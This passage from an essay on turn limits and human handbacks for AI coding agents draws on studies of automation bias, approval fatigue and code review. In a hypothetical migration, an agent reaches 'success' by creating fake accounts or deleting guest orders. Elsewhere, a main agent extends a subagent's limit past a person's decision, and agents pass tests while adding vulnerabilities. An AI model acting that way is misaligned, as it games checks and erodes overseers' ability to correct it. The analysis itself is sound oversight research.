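the harness keeps the branch and the database copy.

The harness can supply most of this from its own records, including the limit, the cost, the changed files and the message to the supplier. It can also run the tests after the limit fires, which uses no turns or tokens. The model is useful for the explanation, which the records don't contain, but the handback should mark it as the agent's account. Otherwise a summary that sounds confident may pass for a checked result. (Whether a busy person reads it carefully is a separate problem.)

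The most useful line is the question at the top. More turns would not help the agent match a guest order to an account that doesn't exist. The shop has to decide whether guest orders may leave the column empty, and no one would have learned that from a bare error message.

Whether to extend or redirect a run depends on where it went wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed coding runs, 18 of which had hit a step limit. The researchers had the agent continue from different points in each run to estimate its chance of success from there. The step that decided the failure came a median of 28% of the way through, and it was never the last step. Extra turns would often have the agent building on a mistake it made much earlier, so returning to an earlier state with new instructions may work better.

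All 47 runs were failures on tasks that the agent solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Of these, 40 contained an explicit sign of failure after the agent's first edit, which suggests that the log will usually help a person decide whether to extend a stopped run. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't be used to estimate how many stopped runs are merely slow and would finish if extended.

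### When nobody answers

The shop's limit might fire at two in the morning, when nobody is available to answer. Some products end the run at that point. Glean makes an AI assistant for companies, and its *Execution limits* explains that a scheduled run fails if it needs a tool that requires manual approval. Ending the run is safe, but wasteful if a person could have answered at nine. OpenAI recommends that an application save the run's state when a review might take time, and resume the same run after the answer arrives. Its kit also works with separate systems that preserve a waiting job when the computer restarts.

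A stored run can still become outdated as new orders arrive, colleagues change the code and passwords expire. The program around the agent may change too. LangChain warns developers not to rename or remove a node that a paused run is about to enter, because the run will fail when it resumes. After a long wait, starting a new run from the handback is often safer.

Before it waits for a person, the harness should also release anything that would block other people's work or keep costing money. An open transaction can block changes to the orders table until it closes, and a rented server costs money all night. If the run has a wall-clock limit, time spent waiting shouldn't count towards it.

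The handback should state what will happen if nobody answers. Silence should not count as permission to continue, because the limit fired so that a person would decide. Usually the best default is to stay stopped, keep the work and pass the question to a second named person after a deadline. But staying stopped isn't always the cautious choice. If the agent had been working on the live database while the shop was closed for maintenance, every hour without an answer would cost sales. The default there should be to restore the backup and reopen, and the developers should test that procedure before the run begins.

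### When the limit extends itself

An application can avoid unanswered handbacks by never asking anyone. A few lines of code are enough:

```
result = run(task, limit = 30)
while result is "limit reached":
    result = resume(session, limit = 30)
return result
```

Each pass stays within its limit, but nobody makes a decision when the harness stops the agent at turns 30, 60, 90 and so on. The failing migration can continue until somebody notices the bill. The agent might also finish the migration badly, for example by creating 1,300 fake accounts or deleting the guest orders at turn 70. The database would then accept the compulsory column, the run would count as a success, and nobody would ask the shop about the guest orders.

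If the developer allows only four automatic resumptions, the program again has a hard limit, this time of 150 turns. The 30-turn limit only determines how often the harness saves and restarts.

Such extensions can be unintentional, because counters often restart with a new call or message. Strands Agents resets its counters on every call. In OpenCode, a user who types "how is it going?" gives the agent another full allowance of steps, probably without realizing it.

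Another agent can also make the decision, as Claude Code's main agent does when it resumes a subagent. In *Gracefully handling GraphRecursionError from subgraphs*, a developer on LangChain's forum asks how a main agent can detect that a subagent has hit its limit, then retry with different settings or switch to a safer path. That may be a sensible way to recover from a small failure, and the main agent often knows more about the task than a person could learn from an error message. But the main agent is also a model with the same goal and perhaps the same mistaken assumptions. If it can grant extra turns that don't count against a fixed total, the subagent's limit no longer returns the decision to a person.

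A person can bypass the decision too, by treating a fired limit as a faulty setting. *How to Resolve the “Maximum iterations of ‘25’ reached” Agent Runtime Error*, a post by PD on the forum of the automation company UiPath, recommends raising the maximum from 25 to 100 and running the agent again. This is right for a task that only needs more steps. But the post doesn't suggest checking what the agent did in the first 25 iterations, and a rerun of the shop's migration might email the supplier again.

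Automatic continuation is compatible with a hard limit if it draws on a budget that it can't increase. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a feature that lets the user set a goal, after which the harness keeps starting new stretches of work until a check of the evidence shows that the agent has reached it. According to Shi, a blogger who has studied Codex's source code, the harness doesn't continue if the user has sent a message, the token budget has run out or the previous stretch produced no activity that counts. The user chose the budget, so the harness uses only what the user has already allowed.

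Nuko Nova Dynamics' *Budgets and caps*, the manual for a small tool that manages long-running goals, shows how to leave extensions to a person. When a goal reaches its token budget, the tool pauses it. A person can type a command that adds 50 continuations, but the command does not raise the token budget, so the next check detects the overrun again.

The strongest case for automatic extension is that people are slow to respond and many runs need only a few more turns. If past runs show that they do, the developers can set a higher limit before the run. The limit should cover the whole task, not each session, and the harness should store the turn count where neither a restart nor a subagent can reset it. For the shop's migration, that could mean a limit of 40 turns, after which a person would have to decide whether to allow turn 41.

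## The person who takes the decision back

Every handback rests on the assumption that the person receiving it can judge whether to extend the run, redirect it or drop it. That person usually hasn't watched the run, may not know the code well and may have several other stopped runs waiting. Engineers met the same problem decades ago in factories and cockpits, where a machine does the routine work and a person takes over when something goes wrong.

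### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. She was a psychologist at University College London, and she wrote mainly about process plants, where automatic controllers run the process and a human operator steps in when conditions become abnormal. Her argument has seven steps:

1. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks.
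2. What remains is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. A practiced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while one who is out of practice sends it swinging above and below the target. Faults also tend to call for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than average at exactly that moment.
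4. Taking over also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, which people acquire and keep by using it. The first operators of an automated plant rely on what they learned when they ran it by hand. Their successors won't have that experience.
5. The operator needs a picture of what the process is doing now. Manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Somebody who has to act at once must do so with minimal information.
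6. Watching the system doesn't supply that picture. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
7. The company installed the controller because it does the job better than the operator. The operator therefore can't check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

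Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

A hard limit avoids part of this problem, since nobody has to stay alert for the moment to step in. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, and that a process shut itself down wherever that is simple and cheap, as it usually is with an agent. Stopping the run also gives the person time, and she found that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

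But a limit can't restore a developer's faded skills or give them an understanding of the current state. It may even make the skills problem worse, because the runs that reach a limit are mostly on hard tasks, and they go to a developer who no longer practices on easy ones. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. A developer could likewise do a few tasks a week without an agent.

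### Experiments on taking over

Psychologists call this difficulty the out-of-the-loop performance problem. SA Technologies, a consultancy that specializes in situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), distinguishes noticing that a system has failed from working out its state. A hard limit removes the need to notice the failure, but the person still has to work out the system's state.

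In an early experiment, researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. After the program failed, people took longer to decide, and the slower decisions were associated with a poorer understanding of the situation. The level of control people had kept was a major factor in how much understanding they lost.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested 30 people on a simulated control task, dividing the work between person and computer in several ways. People recovered less well from automation failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions. A developer whose agent edits the files and runs the commands is in a similar position, even if they approved the plan.

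In one simulator test, an automated car signaled drivers to take the wheel either five or seven seconds before it would reach an obstacle. Drivers could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases, but those with five seconds' warning braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots. Drivers with seven seconds used some of the extra time to decide what to do, which helped them avoid braking suddenly.

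The reaction times matter little for a stopped run, which can be resumed later. The gap between taking control and being ready to use it matters more, because a person can approve ten more turns in two seconds, long before working out whether the agent is on the right track.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to favor an automated system's suggestions and ignore contrary information, even when that information is correct. In one study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although these pilots said in interviews that they wouldn't. Similarly, if a handback ends with the agent's recommendation to allow ten more turns, the person could accept it despite evidence against it.

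Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people have to click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Asking people less often should reduce this fatigue, but automation bias can affect even the first request of the day.

The largest measurement of careless approval is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check that Anthropic was promoting as a replacement for these prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

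The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so the 13.6% may be too low for ordinary work. The decline during sessions may also be partly due to selection, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But even if real developers were three times as careful, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though that figure alone isn't proof of carelessness, because most of the commands are safe.

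Even a careful reader couldn't tell from some prompts what they would allow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. A few reports involved both. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains.

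A high approval rate can also mislead the people who set the limits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If a company's staff extend nearly every stopped run, the limit may be too low, or the staff may have stopped reading what they approve. The company can tell which by checking how many of the extended runs succeeded.

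### How long it takes to understand a run

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, timed people as they checked an agent's work. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged an agent's answers to eight web research tasks. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could read the full record, look at screenshots and search the web themselves, with a soft deadline of five minutes per task. They used the ordinary record of the agent's steps for four tasks and a redesigned version for the other four. The redesigned version also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

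| | Ordinary record | Redesigned record |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The third row follows from the published averages. People accepted nearly half of the wrong answers with either version, and the small gain in accuracy came from no longer rejecting two correct ones. The better summary mainly made people more confident in their wrong judgments. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, since each person judged only eight answers in an hour. The result looks more like automation bias.

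In an earlier study by the same researchers, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the process and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. They also took longer with the list, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half. The study used different tasks for each design and had only 12 participants, so the exact percentages mean little. But the pattern suggests that a handback should state what the agent assumed, because a plausible account of what it did can hide a mistake.

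An agent's assumptions are easy to miss when nobody points them out. In the first of the three studies, participants ran several tasks at once, one of which was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. Six times the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

Four minutes is probably close to the minimum for a handback. Those tasks were short and finished, and each had a single answer to check, whereas a stopped coding run leaves a half-done job. A good display might save a few minutes per handback. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people looked up facts in the records of agent runs, and a new interface saved them an average of 59 seconds on questions about how the agent had spent its time and 74 seconds on questions about the files it had produced. Each handback raises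 several such questions.

People also tend to read less carefully over time. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's output. In another set of interviews, 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking. Until a company has timed its own staff, it can reasonably plan on fifteen minutes for a stopped coding run, the low end of what Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves.

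### The load from 40 runs a day

Suppose a developer's agents do 40 runs a day, and a quarter of them reach the limit. Ten handbacks at 15 minutes each take 2.5 hours. The general formula is:

```
hours = runs x share reaching the limit x minutes per handback / 60
```

| Runs a day | Share reaching the limit | Minutes per handback | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 15 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 25% | 15 | 2.5 |
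| 40 | 50% | 15 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 50% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 80 | 25% | 15 | 5.0 |
| 128 | 25% | 15 | 8.0 |

A lower limit stops more runs. If the share of runs stopped doubles from 25% to 50%, the developer's load also doubles unless each handback becomes quicker to read. Shorter runs leave less to read, but the reading time per handback would have to fall to seven and a half minutes to keep the load the same. A higher limit means fewer handbacks, with more to read in each. As an example of how large a handback can get, the software consultancy Thoughtworks describes a single change that touches 47 files and 3,140 lines, and warns that approval becomes a formality at that size.

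Doubling the number of agents doubles the load without any such compensation, and 128 runs a day would fill an eight-hour day. These figures also leave out the runs that finish. If the developer spends four minutes checking each of the other 30, that adds two hours.

Waiting time grows faster than the load. Suppose that handbacks arrive at random during working hours, that the developer drops other work to take them in order, and that any backlog carries over to the next day. If u is the share of the working day that handbacks take up, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the developer starts on one:

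```
wait = 15 minutes x u / (2 x (1 - u))
```

The average wait is about three and a half minutes with 40 runs a day, 12.5 minutes with 80, and almost two hours with 120. A team that plans to keep its developers fully occupied with handbacks should expect a long queue.

The easiest way to clear that queue is to extend runs without reading the handbacks. At these rates, a developer with one hour a day can properly read the four handbacks that 16 runs produce. Ten handbacks would leave six minutes each, while approving an extension takes a few seconds. This is probably when developers start approving by reflex, although none of these studies measured that for handbacks. The testers who saw 50 prompts in a session were answering much smaller questions in much quicker succession.

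Extending stopped runs by reflex also brings the work back to the developer. In the invented records used earlier to choose a limit, only three of the 44 runs stopped at turn 30 would have succeeded by turn 40. At that rate, a developer who extends all ten of the day's stopped runs by ten turns can expect about nine to return, each with more to read.

Dropping runs by reflex would be better. In the same records, extending every stopped run cost more than it earned, so an overloaded developer would lose little by letting them all end. The developer can set a rule for this in advance, such as having the harness close any low-value run that changed nothing outside its own branch. A person would then see only the runs that affected something else or raised a question about the task. If that removed six of the ten handbacks, the other four would fit into the hour.

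A company can find out whether people are reading handbacks by recording how long they take to decide on each one. It could also occasionally plant a handback that plainly should not get an extension, much as the research company swapped the testers' prompts. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. Planted handbacks should therefore be rare, and the company should tell people about them afterwards.

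A second reader may help less than expected. In one study of pilots, having a second crew member in the cockpit didn't affect automation bias. Other research found that people showed less of this bias when they were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions, which is a reason to give each handback one named owner.

### One handback or many approvals

The usual reply is that approving actions during a run takes people even more time. If each of the 40 runs needed 20 approvals, the developer would get 800 prompts a day. Reading each one for 30 seconds would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, compared with 2.5 hours for the handbacks. The developer also knows the latest time a handback can come, and gets one account of the whole run instead of a series of commands.

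People seem to engage more when they are asked larger questions less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. The comparison isn't exact, because a user may reject a plan just to refine it, while most single commands give no reason to object.

A record of the whole run can also reveal things that no single prompt contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. In the online shop's migration, "run the matching script" looks harmless every time, and only the history shows that three versions have failed with the same error.

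The best experiment on when to check an agent's work is reported in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025). In it, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. They checked the work either only at the end or also at points along the way. A mathematical model set those points by comparing the time each check takes with the expected time to find a mistake, correct it and redo the steps after it. Mistakes carry over to later steps in such tasks, and an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time.

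Checks along the way cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. Each check was also 38% shorter, because people only had to consider the latest steps. The extra checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it went wrong late.

The result favors a few well-placed checks over a single review at the end. But the participants never had to approve every step, so it doesn't show that a few checks are better than constant approvals. The result also raises doubts about hard limits set high enough to let most runs finish, because they bring the person in late, when an early mistake has already spoiled much of the work. A staged limit, with a first stop after the agent has explored the problem and before it has changed much, would come closer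 to what helped in the experiment, but it would return control to the person more often.

Anthropic's automatic check is another compromise. It blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and lets the agent look for a safer way to continue. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks a person what to do, or ends the run if no one is available. The developer is consulted about a few repeatedly blocked runs instead of hundreds of single commands. Anthropic found that an early version missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, and the company still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

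A handback can't replace approval for an action like the shop's email to its supplier, because the agent has already sent the email by the time it reaches the limit. If the shop required approval only for messages to outsiders and changes to live data, its developers would get perhaps one or two prompts per run, few enough to read. Researchers could compare this arrangement with constant approvals by planting the same mistakes in both, then counting how many mistakes people catch and how many minutes they spend.

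## Too little and too much autonomy in coding

Several coding tools have moved toward fewer approval prompts and handbacks, both of which take up developers' time. Coding also offers the best evidence of what goes wrong when agents stop too early or run too long.

### Stopping too soon

The code editor Cursor first limited its agent to 10 tool calls because the feature was experimental, and later raised the limit to 25. In *Get rid of agent limit*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, users asked for unlimited runs, and one argued that stopping the agent partway only made its work worse. In *How to Continue When 25 Tool Call Limit is Reached*, another user complained of having to "babysit Cursor by pressing resume".

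These stops returned control to the user when there was nothing to decide. An agent limited to 25 tool calls stops five times during a task that needs 150. If the developer takes ten minutes to notice each stop, the task is delayed by 50 minutes. The stops also don't save money if the user always resumes. In *Increase the 25 tool calls limit*, a user pointed out that 25 calls counted as one request and that they could immediately start another. According to the same discussion, Cursor's newer Pro plan allows 200 calls.

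Forum posts about a limit come mostly from people it annoys, so they don't show how often stopping at 25 calls was useful. But a tight limit can leave tasks unsolved, as it did in the SWE-bench experiment that limited tool calls.

### How long people let Claude Code work

In its February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic calls each stretch a "turn", but one stretch can include many of the turns that count toward a limit.

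The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that it fell because newcomers gave the agent different work and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at their jobs. Latent Space, a newsletter, reports that the figure rebounded after the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

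People also supervise the agent differently as they gain experience.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Stretches that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Some of them may have turned off approvals because they were tired of clicking. The figures also can't show whether anyone was watching during the 91% of stretches that nobody interrupted.

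People seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. In tool calls by agents that other companies built on Claude, a person was involved 87% of the time on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier used to identify human involvement sometimes detected a person where there was none.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, some limits and approval settings keep users from using capability they already have.

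Anthropic argues that existing models could probably have worked for longer all along, partly because the longest stretches of autonomous work grew smoothly. If better models were the only cause, it would have expected jumps at each release. Inside the company, Claude Code's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

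Each piece of evidence has another possible explanation. Users may switch to new models gradually, which would make a jump in capability look like a smooth rise. Anthropic released two stronger models during the months covered by its internal figures, so its staff may have stepped in less because Claude had improved. METR's five hours are the time a person would need, and an agent might do the same job in 40 minutes. Anthropic says that METR's estimate and its own durations are not directly comparable. At a 50% success rate, a developer would also have to find out which runs had failed.

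Duration is a weak measure of autonomy. If an agent takes 40 minutes to finish a job and a newer version with a faster model and four subagents takes 12, autonomy has fallen by 70% by Anthropic's measure, even though nobody supervises the second run more closely. A command that hangs for half an hour increases the measured autonomy.

Counting what the agent does between messages avoids some of these problems. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each user message set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Claude took about eight actions per message when users kept control of how the work was done, and about 16 when Claude did most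 of the planning.

Users whom a classifier rated as experts in their task prompted about 12 actions per message, compared with five for novices. Only 15% of novice sessions ended in a success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% of sessions at intermediate level or above. A cap of 25 calls would therefore not affect most messages and would mainly stop long chains of work, which come more often from the users most likely to succeed. Anthropic compared similar tasks to reach these figures but didn't assign people to work in different ways, so the longer chains may not have caused the experts' success.

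### Limits in today's coding tools

The crudest way to get a long run is to restart the agent every time it stops. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, an add-on for Claude Code, does this with a "stop hook", a program that runs when the agent tries to end its session. The hook sends the original prompt again, and the agent finds its earlier changes in the files and the version history. A user can set a maximum number of iterations, such as ten, and a phrase, such as "DONE", for the agent to write when the work is complete. The loop ends when the agent writes the phrase or reaches the maximum.

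The phrase depends on the model's judgment, while the maximum is a hard limit. But each iteration can be a whole run, so ten iterations of up to 30 turns allow up to 300 turns. In a version of the plugin for Cursor, described in skills.sh's *ralph-loop* (2026), the phrase is optional and the maximum defaults to 0, which means unlimited, so a user who sets neither starts a loop with no planned end.

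A goal-driven run replaces the repeated prompt with a condition to meet. In Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the user types the condition after the command `/goal`. Whenever the agent stops, a small, fast model classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible. If the condition is not yet met, the agent starts again, guided by the small model's reason. The small model can't run commands or open files, so it can only assess what the agent has shown in the conversation.

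To limit the run's length, Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. This isn't a hard limit, because the small model judges from the conversation whether the clause applies. The displayed turn count also resets when a user resumes the session. The harness returns control on its own after several turns in a row without tool use, but that wouldn't stop an agent that keeps running the same useless command.

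Codex's goals, by contrast, can have a token budget. According to OpenAI, the model can mark a goal as complete if the evidence supports it, but only the user or the harness can pause a goal, resume it or mark its budget as spent.

In "autopilot" mode, GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, keeps working until it judges the task complete, a problem blocks it or the user stops it. Users can also cap the number of times it continues, which GitHub considers especially important when nobody is there to intervene. GitHub's *Command-line commands* gives the default as unlimited, but VibeCodeHQ, a less authoritative site, reports that a release lowered it to five, so it is safer for users to set the number themselves.

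Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, gained a similar autopilot in early 2026. GitHub (2026) describes agents that approve their own actions, retry after errors and work until the task is complete.

The defaults vary widely:

| Tool | What the limit counts | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's agent | Tool calls | 10 at first, then 25, then 200 on the newer Pro plan |
| Visual Studio Code's agent | Requests | 25 |
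| Copilot CLI in autopilot | Continuations | Unlimited, according to GitHub's reference |
| Ralph plugin for Cursor | Repeats of the prompt | Unlimited |
| Claude Code with `/goal` | Nothing, unless the user adds a clause | No fixed number |

The figure for Visual Studio Code comes from its *AI settings reference*, which also lists an experimental option, off by default, that has a separate model check whether the work is finished. Cursor has gone further with agents for software tasks that take hours or days, which TestingCatalog's *Cursor launches long-running agents for Ultra+ users* describes as a preview for customers on higher tiers.

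As these counts have risen or disappeared, companies have added limits on spending. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) describes how a user can cap the credits that a whole session uses, including its subagents and background work. When an interactive session reaches the cap, Copilot asks the user to raise or adjust it and then continues from where it stopped. This interrupts people less than a stop every 25 calls, and they can judge whether the task is worth more money.

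### Drift from the request

A longer run gives an agent more chances to build something the user didn't want. GitHub recommends autopilot for well-defined tasks and warns that vague instructions can produce changes that need repairs before anyone can use them. If an agent misunderstands the task and nobody looks at the work early, it builds its later changes on that misunderstanding.

Even when the specification is clear, an agent's code can become harder to extend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage the agent receives a new specification and has to extend its earlier code, without ever seeing the tests used to score it. In one problem it builds a tool for searching Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, and later for three more languages. An agent that writes the rules for Python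 into the core of the program at the first stage faces a chain of rewrites both times the specification adds languages.

None of the 15 models completed any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of stages. That measure is strict, because tests from earlier stages carry forward and one early mistake can make every later stage fail. But the agents also did worse on basic features as problems went on, passing all the core tests at 64.6% of first stages and 35.5% of last stages. The average cost of a stage more than doubled.

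Orlanski and colleagues also found that complexity became more concentrated in a few overgrown functions in 77% of the problem runs, and that the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. Both changes were less frequent and smaller in 473 human-maintained Python projects. Telling agents to write cleaner code improved their initial code but did not slow its decline. It also raised the cost per stage by 12.1% on average and lowered the share of correct solutions by 2.3 percentage points.

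The only limit on each run was two hours of wall-clock time, and nobody reviewed anything between stages, so the experiment shows what happens without review but not how much review would help. Newer models may also do better. Still, a person who reads the design after the first stage could change it with little work, whereas changing it after the fifth stage would probably mean rewriting most of the program.

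### More code than people can review

Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the main code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on its commercial AI tools.

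The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI use caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues' main estimate is that it multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5. The added pull requests were larger than before and contained more new features and bug fixes, so developers don't seem to have reached the goal by splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

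Review did not keep pace.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. Because the share of pull requests reviewed by another person also fell, the number without such a review rose roughly ninefold. People commented on more pull requests in total than before, but the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month, so most of the extra reviewing was approvals without comment.

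Spending grew even faster. Claude Code tokens cost $42 per developer per month in July 2025 and $856 in April 2026, or roughly $1.60 and $19 per pull request. Even $19 is much less than an hour of a developer's time costs. At this company, time to read the code was probably scarcer than money to generate it.

The company has seen no clear sign of damage so far. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and merged AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss security holes, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Bug-fix pull requests per developer also grew 2.6 times, while those for new features grew 2.1 times, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code.

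Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often somebody other than the author reviewed pull requests in the open-source AI projects of 224 organizations. The rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI, but fell below 30% for the heaviest users of automation, called "fleet operators" in the paper. Colleagues reviewed only about half of these contributors' work even in early 2024, before coding agents were common, so part of the gap comes from who they are. There was also a smaller gap between AI and other pull requests, but it disappeared after weighting the figures by contributor.

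A turn limit does little about this bottleneck, because a hundred short runs can produce as much unread code as ten long ones. A company could limit unread code directly, for instance by not letting an agent start new work while its owner has five pull requests waiting for review. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review.

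### Security after repeated revisions

The study most often cited against unreviewed loops is small and uses an old model. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o revise each of ten C and Java code samples ten times in a row, with no person checking between rounds. All ten samples had passed a security review before the first round. The number of critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. Samples averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities of any kind after the first round and 6.2 over the last three.

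The number of vulnerabilities varied widely with the instructions. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities in total, requests for speed to 124 and requests for better security to 38. In one case the model was asked to speed up a function that reserves memory. It removed a safety check in the first round, and by the tenth it had written complicated code that risked overflowing the reserved space.

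The experiment overstates the danger of ordinary long runs. The code was secure at the start, so new mistakes could only make it worse, and the model had to keep changing it even when it needed no changes. The model also received no test results or security warnings. Shukla and colleagues recommend human review between rounds, but they had no comparison group with human review, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

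Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, studied how feedback to a model affects the security of code that sets up cloud servers and storage. After each of up to five rounds, a program checked the code against security rules and the model received the errors to fix. Over the rounds, the share of checks passed rose from 73% to about 83%. In 13.8% of cases, however, at least one check that had passed failed after a repair. That figure fell to 3.3% under a stricter count, which ignores cases where the same check still passed for another part of the system.

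The stricter count misses some regressions, such as a repair that leaves one of two storage areas unencrypted, because the other area still passes. The true rate is probably between the two. About 37% of the regressions in the broader count disappeared in later rounds. Agyekum and Santos advise stopping after the third round, although the overall pass rate peaked in the fourth and fell slightly in the fifth. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash and a Mistral model from 2024, so their method for finding the cutoff is more useful than the three-round cutoff itself.

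Adding a security checker to the loop doesn't completely solve the problem. Agyekum and Santos also summarize an earlier experiment in which a scanner decided which revisions to accept, and hidden security deterioration rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) analyzes 170 cases in which agents' code met the basic verification criteria but failed the security purpose of the task. In 41 of them, the agent had introduced a new vulnerability. Because the sample includes only failures, it doesn't show how often agents fail this way, but it does show that passing tests can't rule out such failures.

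Unreviewed flaws may also spread. In experiments reported in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), agents wrote less secure code when related code in the same project was insecure, and the effect grew with the amount of insecure code. The researchers argue that one accepted flaw can become a template for later changes, including those made by the best agents. They tested only a single step, so the spread of flaws over many changes is their extrapolation.

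Agents' code does not look unusually dangerous on average. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares the pull requests of five coding agents with those of people, and no class of vulnerability was more common in the agents' work overall. Passwords and keys written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. But the rate for Claude Code was 3.3%, so a company can't rely on the average to judge the agent it uses.

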